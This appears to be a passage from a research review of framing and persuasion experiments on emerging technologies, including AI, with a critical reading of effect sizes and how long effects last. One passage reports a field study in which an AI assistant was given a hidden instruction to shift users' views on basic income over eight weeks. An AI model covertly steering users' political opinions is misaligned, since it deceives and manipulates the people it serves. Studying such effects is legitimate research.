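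It is hard to know which argument is strong before the debate starts. In the 2021 geoengineering experiment, the two texts had received similar ratings beforehand, but only the warning changed support. If researchers call a message strong only after it has won, the theory fits any result and so can't predict one. Ratings taken beforehand avoid that problem, but they can be a poor guide to how messages perform against each other.

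An American experiment on climate change produced a similarly lopsided result. Researchers tested four promising arguments for action, based on economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship and public health. The arguments had little or no effect on beliefs about climate change, but a message denying human-caused climate change lowered belief in the problem, belief in the science and support for aggressive cuts in emissions. Someone who denies climate change doesn't need to dispute the promised jobs or health benefits, because those promises depend on the problem being real.

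### What does doubt about the science do?

Opponents can go further and attack the way people use science in general. In 2014, Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook published two survey experiments on politicization, in which a technical question becomes a contest between parties or interests. Some participants read that advocates select evidence to support their own agendas, and that this makes it hard to know what the science shows. Others read about the environmental benefits of nuclear power, with or without a statement that scientists agreed about them.

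The message about politics lowered support for using nuclear power. It also stopped the environmental argument from working, and citing a scientific consensus did not change that. References to health risks also lowered support when people read them alongside other messages.

This approach is easy for an opponent, who can dismiss all the evidence at once by saying that everybody distorts it, without having to find contrary evidence about emissions. The accusation can also be true. Companies and campaigners do quote science selectively, and a reader who learns this has some reason to trust both less, so lower support doesn't by itself prove that people reasoned badly.

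The effect doesn't appear in every study. In the 2021 geoengineering experiment, a paragraph about politics did not significantly strengthen the warning it accompanied, possibly because the warning had already described scientists as divided.

News stories can create doubt without mentioning politics. NC State University's *Nuance or Conflict?* describes an experiment in which 250 students answered questions about nanotechnology. One group first read a news story in which scientists flatly contradicted each other. A second group read about the same kind of disagreement with each scientist's caveats included, a third read a story without quotations, and a control group read nothing. In most comparisons, the stories made no significant difference to how risky the students thought the technology was.

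The exception was the students most willing to defer to scientists. Among them, those who read about open conflict saw more risk than those who read the version with caveats, and those who read no quotations or no story at all fell about halfway between. This makes sense, since a dispute among experts matters most to people who rely on them. But each group had only about 60 students, and only some of those were deferential, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

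### Which choice counts as the status quo?

Bolsen, Druckman and Cook inferred that doubt biases people towards the status quo. A person who can't tell whose evidence to trust has little reason to accept a change.

For nuclear power, it isn't obvious what counts as the status quo. American nuclear plants already generated about a fifth of the country's electricity, so preferring the status quo could have meant keeping them running. The fall in support fits the theory if participants thought of nuclear power as something the country would be adopting or expanding. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who had just read about advocates distorting evidence discounted the case for the technology.

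The same ambiguity affects predictions about AI. Many people already use chatbots at work, so a new licensing rule would change the status quo, and doubt about the evidence of danger might lower support for it. For a much more powerful system that nobody has released, doubt might instead make people want to wait. A pause in development is harder to classify because it would leave today's products alone but interrupt work that companies are already doing. Both sides would have reason to describe their preferred policy as the status quo, and the nuclear experiments can't show which description the public would accept.

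### Advance warnings and later corrections

In 2015, Bolsen and Druckman tested two defences against politicization in nationally representative experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes. The experiments combined a statement of scientific consensus in favour of each technology with a message that cast doubt on the science. Some participants got an advance warning to disregard such attempts to politicize the issue, while others got a correction after reading the message.

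Without a defence, the message casting doubt undermined the consensus statement. The advance warning, which reached people before they had an opinion to defend, protected the statement for both technologies. Corrections were less reliable, and worked when people were motivated to form an accurate opinion. This fits what happened after the exit poll, when people who had formed an opinion about nanotubes judged new facts by whether they agreed with it.

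Outside an experiment, whoever issues the warning has to guess what the attack will be and reach people before it does. That is easier for an obscure technology than for one people have argued about for years. A warning could also protect a claim that deserves scrutiny. If a company tells the public to ignore "politicized" doubts about its product, people may dismiss sound criticism too. The experiments measured whether the warning preserved the effect of a consensus statement, and preserving that effect is useful only to the extent that the consensus is right.

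### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Chong and Druckman's account concerns the strength of messages, but people can disagree about which message is strong. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested whether balanced information would bring Americans together or divide them. They surveyed 1,862 people in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and one on its risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and threats to privacy. The order of the two paragraphs was random.

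The researchers had also measured people's values on two scales. One runs from hierarchical people, who are comfortable with differences of rank and authority, to egalitarians, who want to reduce them. The other runs from individualists, who want people to make their own choices with little interference, to communitarians, who put more weight on the group's needs. Earlier research had found that hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss environmental and technological risks and egalitarian communitarians tend to take them seriously.

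Everyone then said whether nanotechnology's benefits would outweigh its risks. The table gives average answers on a four-point scale, where higher numbers are more favourable.

| Group | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
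| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

The two paragraphs changed opinion in opposite directions among people with opposing values, although the first row alone suggests that they cancelled out. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information, but clearly less favourable with it. The order of liberals and conservatives also reversed.

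These are small changes. If the standard deviation was around 0.9 points, a reasonable guess for a four-point scale, each of the two opposing groups moved by about 0.18 standard deviations. The evidence is also weaker than the paper's confident tone suggests. If the four combinations of values were about equally common, fewer than 90 people with each combination read the two paragraphs. Braman and colleagues also compared many groups and used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly.

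Hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians shifted equally towards seeing risk, although the hierarchical group's values should have pulled them in both directions. So individualism may have mattered more than attitudes to social rank.

The division also doesn't prove that anyone processed the facts unfairly. The question asked people to weigh benefits against risks, and people with different values can reasonably weigh them differently. An individualist might care more about better consumer goods, and a communitarian more about pollution. The researchers favour the explanation that people more readily believe an activity is safe if they already admire it, but their single question can't distinguish between these possibilities.

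The experiment counts against the theory that learning about nanotechnology makes people like it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology did expect its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But the familiar group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and knowing about nanotechnology can't explain that. People who worry less about such things in general were probably more likely to read about nanotechnology in the first place. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, also reports no support for the idea that familiarity produces approval.

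### Who makes the argument, and about which use?

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises two later experiments in which the same team looked for ways to widen or narrow the division. In one, fictional policy experts with recognisable values presented the arguments. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts of each kind appeared on both sides, the views of people with different values converged.

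People may treat shared values as a sign of trustworthiness, which makes some sense when they can't check the science themselves. If a campaign's argument comes from only one cultural camp, it may therefore put off the other, even if the argument is good. A mixed group of supporters could prevent that, but the experts in this experiment were invented, and real experts have reputations.

The other experiment emphasised different uses of nanotechnology before people read the balanced information. When it emphasised consumer goods, people with pro-commerce values saw greater benefits and those suspicious of commerce saw greater risks. Emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. The researchers hoped that a commercial product for cleaning up the environment would appeal to both groups, but it did not reduce the division.

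Messages about using nanotechnology to protect people from arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons made nanotechnology itself seem riskier. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that anxiety about the danger spread to the technology meant to reduce it. So a message about a technology's benefits can also give people a reason to fear it, which makes it harder to match the message with an equally strong warning.

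### Party cues about nuclear power

Nuclear power is a more partisan subject than nanotechnology was. In 2022, Gallup found that 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats favoured it. An online experiment with 1,634 Republicans and Democrats tested whether people respond to the views of scientists, their own party or the opposing party.

Participants first guessed what percentage of one of these groups supported expanding nuclear power. They then read a survey figure, such as 65% for scientists, and guessed again. Those who saw the scientists' figure raised their guesses by about nine percentage points more than those who saw a party's figure. More conservative participants raised their guesses less after reading the scientists' figure.

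Participants who saw their own party's figure raised their guesses by about seven points less, or lowered them by about seven points more, than those who saw the other party's. The researchers describe this as resembling a backfire effect. A simpler explanation is that people may have overestimated how many members of their party shared a particular view, and so lowered their guesses when they saw the correct figure.

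The effect on attitudes to nuclear power itself is harder to interpret. The researchers report that higher estimates of agreement went with more favourable attitudes, but in another analysis they linked the increase in estimates caused by the scientists' figure to less favourable attitudes. The experiment also had no control group, since every participant saw a figure.

The experiment also replaced "nuclear" with "atomic" for some participants, in case the unfamiliar word had fewer associations with weapons and waste. The change didn't improve attitudes to the technology. People who read "atomic" trusted scientists less (d of about 0.26), perhaps because the wording seemed evasive.

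Telling Democrats what percentage of their party supports nuclear power is a mild form of party influence. A party leader who attacks a technology on television tells voters which side to take and often gives them a reason. None of the experiments on nanotechnology or nuclear power described here tested the effect of such an attack, so we can probably learn little from them about how strongly opinion would respond if party leaders made a technology a campaign issue.

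### Why did GM food cause a fight when nanotechnology didn't?

In 2009, Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was poised to cause political conflict, as nuclear power and GM organisms had. John Gastil, another member of the research team, similarly said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that once the technology got more attention, attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change.

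GM food had already caused such a conflict in Europe. American GM soybeans arrived there in 1996, the same year the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. Many Europeans had just learned that official reassurances about food could be wrong. Environmental groups campaigned against GM crops, British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

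Nanotechnology never became a public fight on that scale. It entered sunscreens, clothing and electronics without a sustained campaign against it or a clear division between parties. The 2006 experiment showed how people might divide if they all read the arguments, but most people never had to read them. Two paragraphs of text can be enough to divide opinion on a survey, but a political conflict requires organisations that keep making the argument and a decision for them to contest.

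The two technologies differed in other ways that may explain why their histories diverged. GM food was a recognisable product that people ate and shops could refuse to sell. "Nanotechnology" covered many unrelated materials, so opponents had no single product to boycott. These explanations are plausible but hard to test with two cases. The properties of a technology can't be the whole explanation, because Americans were eating the same GM crops with much less conflict.

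An experiment on an unfamiliar technology therefore measures how people respond before campaigns and parties have taken sides. If they later do, the same message may have a smaller effect because people have already heard it and its rebuttal. It may also have opposite effects on different groups. In that case, the average effect from an early experiment would be a poor forecast, even if it was accurate at the time.

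This limits what we can infer about AI from the nanotechnology experiments, because companies, campaigners and politicians already argue about AI in public. The experiments on nuclear power and fracking are closer matches, since people had heard about both for years. Even those can't give us a fixed amount by which competition reduces framing effects, because the reduction depends on who replies, how convincing the reply is and whether voters see the issue as partisan.

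## How long do the effects last?

In most experiments on competing messages, people read both sides in one sitting. Outside an experiment, the reply to a warning may reach someone weeks later, when the warning may have lost much of its effect. A campaign that wants a new law also needs opinion to stay changed until legislators vote.

A single news article can still influence opinion two weeks later, at least on a subject that nobody else is discussing. But even for a 14-minute conversation with a very persuasive AI system, only about a seventh of the effect remained after roughly ten months.

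### Measuring what is left

Suppose that people who have just read a warning about self-driving cars score 0.5 points higher than the control group on support for licensing, and that the gap is 0.2 points a month later. The warning has kept 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of its effect, and researchers call this share its durability. They also have to question the control group again, because a fatal crash in the news that month might raise support in both groups. A researcher who looked only at the people who read the warning would then attribute the crash's effect to the warning.

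Dropout between surveys can undo the random assignment. If people alarmed by the warning are more likely to take the second survey, the warned group will look more worried than it is. Researchers can check whether return rates differ between groups and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. They should also calculate the initial effect using only the people who came back, because otherwise the ratio of the later effect to the initial one compares different sets of people.

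Asking people the same question twice can make the effect look more durable than it is, because someone who remembers answering 6 last week may answer 6 again to be consistent. The first survey may also prompt people to read about the subject, which could change their second answer.

Outside news can distort the result even when it reaches both groups equally. If newspapers report heavily on crashes, the control group gets the same warning and comes to share the treated group's opinion. The effect then seems to have faded, although nobody who read the warning in the experiment has changed their mind. If there is no news at all, nobody rebuts the warning, and its effect may last longer than it would in a real dispute.

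A small follow-up study can miss an effect that has shrunk but not disappeared. If the average effect on attitudes that Amsalem and Zoizner found (d = 0.41) shrank to 15% of its original size, or about 0.06, a researcher would need about 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When a follow-up with 100 people per group finds no effect, the effect may be gone or may just be too small for the study to detect.

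### Two weeks after a news article

Some early studies concluded that framing effects fade quickly and others that they persist, according to a review in *Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010). Most of the studies followed up with participants only once and gave little explanation for the delay they chose.

In *Getting real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese ran a standard framing experiment with 625 people and measured opinions again after one day, one week and two weeks. The effect, which they called "surprisingly persistent", was still there at two weeks.

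The framing effect lasted longest among people who knew a moderate amount about politics and faded much faster among those who knew a lot or very little. The political scientist John Zaller suggested a reason in 1992, and *The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time* (Lecheler, Keer and colleagues, 2015) applies it to framing. People with moderate knowledge pay enough attention to absorb a message but don't know enough to resist it. Those who know little soon forget the argument, and those who know a lot return to the views they already had. Dividing 625 people by knowledge, message and delay leaves small groups, so this pattern is less certain than the overall result.

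Lecheler's thesis describes a larger Dutch experiment. It involved 1,324 people and an article about Bulgaria and Romania, which had joined the European Union in 2007. One version stressed the economic opportunities the two countries offered, and the other stressed the economic risks. To limit repeated questioning, the researchers measured each person's opinion only twice, straight after the article and again 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later. They told participants to expect another survey but not that it would contain the same questions.

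Return rates ranged from 60% after a day to 87% after 15 minutes. Only 6% of participants had seen any news on the subject in between, hardly anyone had discussed it, and Dutch newspapers had printed almost nothing about it. The measurement was therefore unusually free of outside influence, but it also didn't test how the effect holds up when opponents reply. In two other experiments in the thesis, Lecheler found large framing effects on a trade issue of low public importance and none on a welfare issue of high importance. Experiments on obscure subjects may therefore overstate both how large framing effects are and how long they last.

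### Does repeating a message make it last?

Some participants in the larger Dutch experiment read a second article just before the second questionnaire. When this article made the same case as the first, their average opinion changed by less than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and not always toward the articles' position. The published version of the study, *What a difference a day makes?*, concludes that repetition doesn't systematically strengthen a framing effect, although it can when the second article follows soon after the first.

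Reading four articles had more effect than reading two. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues randomly assigned 296 Dutch people to read about either the advantages or the disadvantages of spending more on care for the elderly. Some read one article, while others read four different articles with the same slant over two weeks. The researchers measured opinion at the start, after two weeks and after six weeks, and only 6% of participants dropped out.

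Repeated reading produced stronger effects. According to Communication Currents, a magazine of the National Communication Association, people who had read one article still showed some effect after two weeks but none after six. Those who had read four still showed an effect at six weeks, a month after the last article.

The groups had only 63 to 87 people each, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect of the single article. Despite random assignment, one group was also younger, with an average age of 48 compared with 56 to 59 in the others, and age could affect people's views on care for the elderly. The researchers adjusted for age, but a larger experiment would be more convincing.

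Repetition may also fail if people barely notice the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people used an AI assistant with a hidden instruction to influence their views on a universal basic income. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with no clear sign that the effect was growing. One open conversation on the subject moved opinion about ten times as much, but the researchers measured that effect straight after the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show which approach would have had the larger effect two months later.

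### When does the latest message win?

In 2010, Chong and Druckman published two experiments, one about the Patriot Act (an American counterterrorism law) and one about limits on urban growth. In both, people received opposing arguments days or weeks apart. Most gave more weight to the latest argument because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

The exceptions were people who judged each argument as they read it. Chong and Druckman encouraged this by asking some participants how each statement affected their support for the policy, while others rated a feature of its wording. People who form an opinion as they read can forget the arguments and still remember their conclusion, so a later message has to change an existing opinion. Otherwise, they have to form an opinion when the pollster asks, from whatever arguments come to mind, usually the most recent ones.

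People are also less likely to compare messages that arrive weeks apart, so a weak argument may be more persuasive if it comes three weeks after the strong argument it is meant to answer, when few people remember the earlier one.

Lecheler's larger experiment tested opposing articles at four intervals. The table shows average opinion on the seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean a more favourable view of the two countries' economic role. The first number in each cell is the average after the first article, and the second is the average after the opposing one.

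| Time between articles | Opportunities, then risks | Risks, then opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.10, then 3.86 | 2.71, then 3.33 |
| One day | 4.14, then 3.81 | 3.32, then 3.92 |
| One week | 4.45, then 3.97 | 3.39, then 4.03 |
| Two weeks | 4.46, then 3.51 | 3.38, then 3.94 |

Every group moved towards the second article, and the change was statistically significant in six of the eight. Lecheler concludes that the latest message has the strongest influence, but the averages support a weaker claim. After a day or a week, people who had read the articles in opposite orders ended up with almost the same opinion, as they would if both articles counted equally. People were clearly closer to the article they had read last only at two weeks, by 0.43 points. Those two groups had 33 and 25 people, so even that gap could be due to chance. Some of the movement would probably have happened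 without a second article, because the effect of the first was wearing off.

In all these studies, the researchers chose what participants read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let people choose for themselves in an experiment on health care policy, and participants' early opinions lasted instead of fading. People tended to look for more information that agreed with the first message they had seen, and they found later opposing messages less persuasive.

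So a message can keep influencing opinion after its direct effect fades if it changes what people read next. This is more likely when the subject interests them enough to look for information. People who never seek out news about a technology will remain open to the most recent message they saw.

### Climate coverage over four surveys

Climate change is a harder test than Bulgaria's economic prospects, because Americans have argued about it for decades. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood randomly varied which climate change articles people saw during a series of four surveys, the last of which had 2,898 participants.

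Reading articles about climate science immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and raised their support for government action, including among Republicans. Both effects then faded. Opinion articles by sceptics also weakened them, whereas news stories about the parties' disagreement over climate did not. Porter told GW Today, George Washington University's news site, that sceptical articles "all but eliminated" the gains. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the scientific consensus after reading a sceptical article.

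This evidence is among the most relevant to AI safety policy because the researchers measured support for government action and tested a realistic reply. But participants had probably already heard of the scientific findings in the articles, and readers might better remember a danger that is new to them.

The contrast with the Dutch experiments fits the wider literature. In *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), Lecheler and de Vreese reviewed studies that measured framing effects over time. Most reported effects that lasted beyond the first exposure, but how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames. The review found little evidence on how long effects on emotions or behaviour last.

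Its general finding may be somewhat optimistic, since researchers have little reason to follow up with participants when a message had no effect at first. In the bachelor's thesis *Welche Evidenz liegt zur kurzfristigen und langfristigen Änderung politischer Einstellungen durch Medienframes vor?*, Glarmin (2023) covered only studies that took prior attitudes into account and judged effects over four weeks to be rather weak.

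### Ten months after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of persuasive conversations with AI. People recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then had a typed conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

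In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants back. In the three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated the same positions again after five to ten months (median ten). The table shows how many points higher agreement was in the persuaded groups than in the control group. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

| Persuader | Straight afterwards | At the follow-up | Range at the follow-up |
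|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI systems' effect was small but still detectable, while the humans' was indistinguishable from zero. The 1.5-point difference was statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the AI systems retained 14% of their initial effect and the humans 5%. These estimates are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion fades more slowly, since either group could have kept as much as a quarter of its effect. The AI systems' remaining lead may be due only to their larger initial effect.

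Dropout doesn't easily explain the result. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the AI advantage remained when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about those who didn't return. The researchers also calculated the initial effects from the conversations they could follow up. However, they registered a plan in advance only for the main experiments, not for the follow-up.

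An effect that remains after so many months is also evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Someone who changed their answer out of politeness in the winter would have little reason to remember and repeat it in September.

Effects on behaviour may be even shorter-lived. In a separate study, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did. About four and a half months later, when participants could donate from another £1 bonus, the researchers found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

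### How a conversation differs from a frame

A framed message is often a paragraph or less, whereas the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants could object, ask questions and get answers. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to rely on information. In the first two studies, the systems made an average of about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the champion debaters.

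Conversations with an AI persuade people more than written messages do, and not only because they are longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, compared reading a 200-word persuasive message by an AI with talking to the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, which implies effects of roughly 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message.

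The difference affects how long effects last as well as how large they are. In *Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?* (2012), Christian Baden and Sophie Lecheler argue that a message has a lasting effect only if it durably changes what a person knows. A reminder of something familiar makes it easier to recall for a while, and then the effect disappears. A new fact, or a new connection between two facts, can stay in memory and influence later judgments. If they are right, the effects of an information-heavy conversation should last longer than those of most frames, and 14% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how much of a short message's effect would remain after ten months. A frame that introduces a new danger could be an exception.

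### Why a half-life is misleading

Dividing the AI systems' later effect by their initial effect gives 1.9/12.9, or about 15%. (The paper's 14% presumably comes from unrounded figures.) It is tempting to turn this into a half-life, the time an effect takes to fall by half. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, which mathematicians call exponential decay, and if everyone had waited ten months, the half-life would be:

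10 × ln(2) / ln(12.9 / 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months

Even on that assumption, the estimate is rough, because the range of 0.4 to 3.3 points at the follow-up corresponds to half-lives of about two to five months. Some people took the follow-up after only five months, so the average delay was shorter than ten months and the true half-life would be a little shorter.

Exponential decay is probably the wrong assumption. With a half-life of 3.6 months, about 83% of the effect should remain after one month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that only 36% to 42% remained after a month, which implies a half-life of roughly three weeks. At that rate, an initial effect of 12.9 points would have fallen to less than 0.01 points after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points.

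A curve that drops quickly and then levels off fits both results better. For example, if 15% of the effect never fades and the rest halves every 17 days, about 39% would remain after one month and 15% after ten months. Baden and Lecheler's theory would explain such a curve, because the part of the effect that comes from easier recall would fade fast and the part that comes from new knowledge would last. Differences between people would also explain it. If some people forget within days and others hardly forget at all, the average effect falls steeply at first and slowly later.

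Two measurements can't establish the exact shape of the decay, especially since they come from different studies with different AI models and participants. But they show why extrapolating from a short follow-up is risky. A researcher with only the one-month result who assumed exponential decay would have predicted no remaining effect by autumn, while one with only the ten-month result would have badly overestimated how much survived the first few weeks.

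### How little anyone has measured on new technologies

Long follow-ups are rare on any subject. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021) reviewed 131 articles on media effects published in five leading communication journals between 1972 and 2019. Only 15% treated long-term effects as a main question. Of the 39 articles on framing, a third followed people over time, usually for days or weeks.

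Almost no evidence exists on how long framing effects last for emerging technologies. Researchers recontacted voters from the exit poll on GM food and nanotubes after about ten days, but mainly to see how they judged new facts. Bolsen and colleagues recontacted the participants in their solar geoengineering study after five days and gave some of them another message. Polls on nuclear power cover decades, but too much else changed after each accident for them to show how fast the effect of a warning fades.

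None of those experiments on new technologies tracked the effects of a warning for as long as a month. The ten-month figure comes from conversations about British policy, so applying it to warnings about a new technology means assuming that the subject makes little difference.

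## Do one-sided messages and agent wording work the same way for AI?

Experiments on AI reproduce several of the older findings. Warnings change beliefs about the technology more than promises do, and both change beliefs far more than they change support for regulation. Replacing agent wording with tool wording has little or no measurable effect on most opinions, but describing an AI system as doing the work by itself can change whom people credit or blame.

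### Two news articles about AI

The team that tested warnings about solar geoengineering in 2021 ran a similar experiment on AI in May 2024. They surveyed 3,165 Americans, a sample that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI as the ability of computers to learn and act like humans, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, including more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work and personalised lessons. A third group instead read an article of similar length that covered the same subjects negatively, warning, for example, that students might stop learning to write.

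The risk article made people's beliefs about AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points more negative on a seven-point scale, and the benefit article made them 0.40 points more positive. The risk article had twice the effect of the benefit article, compared with about four times in the team's 2022 experiment on solar geoengineering. The two AI articles covered the same subjects at nearly the same length, so this comparison is fairer than the earlier one.

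Support for regulation changed much less. Participants were asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate the further development of AI. The risk article raised the average answer by 0.21 points, and the benefit article had no significant effect. The reported p-value implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the risk article's effect was about d = 0.12. On the bell-curve conversion, that would raise the share of a group above the midpoint from 50% to about 55%.

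Readers may have thought that schools, hospitals and employers should deal with the problems in the article, or they may have doubted that the government could. The question also didn't mention a particular law. The risk article increased support slightly more, by 0.31 points, for the more specific statement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. That is close to a demand for testing before release, but someone can want scientists to be careful without wanting a law that requires it.

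The study's published text gives the same effects, +0.24 and −0.67, and the same p-values for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and for support for developing AI. A copying error seems more likely than two different questions producing identical results, so one pair of numbers may be wrong.

The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule could have made the other groups more attentive on average. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. The researchers may have planned a larger control group, but if the rule caused much of the difference in size, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

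### Can one sentence change opinion?

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested much shorter messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. One group read a sentence about AI making people safer, improving lives and solving many of the world's problems. Another read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

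The researchers combined answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it into a single score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. The average was 2.50 in the control group, 2.59 after the promise, 2.41 after the warning and 2.55 after both. Neither sentence had a significant effect relative to the control group. The gap between the promise and the warning was significant but small (d = 0.17). Because the score includes the question about a ban, we can't tell from it whether the messages affected support for the technology differently from support for controlling it.

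The experiment also varied the pictures. Some people saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, others friendly-looking robots, and others hostile machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no significant difference on their own, which resembles the result for the "killer robots" label, but they did influence how people responded to the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the promise came with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with the film villains. With 16 groups of about 120 people each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 0.3 points between the highest and lowest, compared with the 0.48 observed here.

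The 2024 risk article had a much larger effect than the one-sentence warning from 2020. If the published figure is right, the article lowered support for developing AI by a d of about 0.37, compared with about 0.10 for the warning. The 2024 benefit article, at about 0.14, had hardly more effect than the one-sentence promise from 2020. If people respond less to arguments they have already heard, the articles should have had less effect than the sentences, because ChatGPT had made AI a constant subject of news in between.

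Length and detail may explain the difference. Cobb's nanotechnology survey found that specific risks and benefits influenced people more than general claims did, and a sentence about "many dangers" is very general. But the two AI experiments also differed in their questions, arguments and dates, so we can't tell from them how much the extra detail contributed.

### Do promises of benefits weaken support for regulation?

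One experiment seems to contradict the finding that good news about AI leaves support for regulation unchanged. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Some read that AI could greatly reduce energy use and carbon emissions from buildings. Others read that AI could come to use as much electricity as a country such as Ireland or the Netherlands. Each message cited a scientific source for half its readers and a news article for the other half. A control group read neither message.

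The table shows how answers differed from the control group in this experiment and the one from 2024.

| Question | Scale | Risk message | Benefit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health and other areas (2024) | 1 to 7 | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Importance of federal regulation of AI (2024) | 1 to 7 | +0.21 | No significant change |
| AI's effect on the environment (2025) | −100 to 100 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
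| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies (2025) | −100 to 100 | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling (2025) | −100 to 100 | −6.3 | +15.4 |

The two versions of the positive message combined did not significantly lower support for regulation, even on the one-tailed test that Brodeur and colleagues had planned, although their abstract lists this among the effects of positive messages. Only the version citing a news article had a significant effect on that test. The source made almost no difference to other answers, so the difference between the two versions is probably due to chance. The negative message's effect on support for regulation was significant on a one-tailed test but narrowly missed significance on a two-tailed one.

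The results of the two experiments may be consistent. Judging by the reported margins of error, the 2025 benefit message lowered support for regulation by a d of about 0.08. The 2024 experiment could easily have missed an effect that small, because it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.12 or larger. The 2025 risk message raised support for regulation by a d of about 0.11, almost the same as in 2024, although one message was about electricity and the other about jobs, schools and surveillance.

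If benefit messages did have different effects in the two experiments, the reason might be that participants answered different questions. Someone who learns that AI will save energy has less reason to want *environmental* rules for AI companies, but someone who learns that AI will improve diagnoses can still want the government to regulate it, perhaps to make sure the diagnoses are right.

The result for subsidies supports this explanation. The benefit message, which was about energy use in buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling (d of about 0.28) by more than three times its apparent effect on support for regulation. The risk message was about AI's electricity use in general. Its effect on support for subsidies was smaller, and was significant only when the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. A message seems to affect support for a policy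 more when it bears directly on the reason for that policy.

As with solar geoengineering, the warning also changed a wider range of beliefs than the benefit message did. People who read about AI's electricity use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and expected to use chatbots less. The benefit message changed neither, though it did make people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, where information about saving energy is obviously useful to a buyer.

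### The same facts in agent and tool wording

None of those experiments tested agent wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing agent against tool wording for any of the technologies discussed so far. Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected responses from 900 Americans with no background in computer science or AI, and analysed those of the 815 who passed a reading test.

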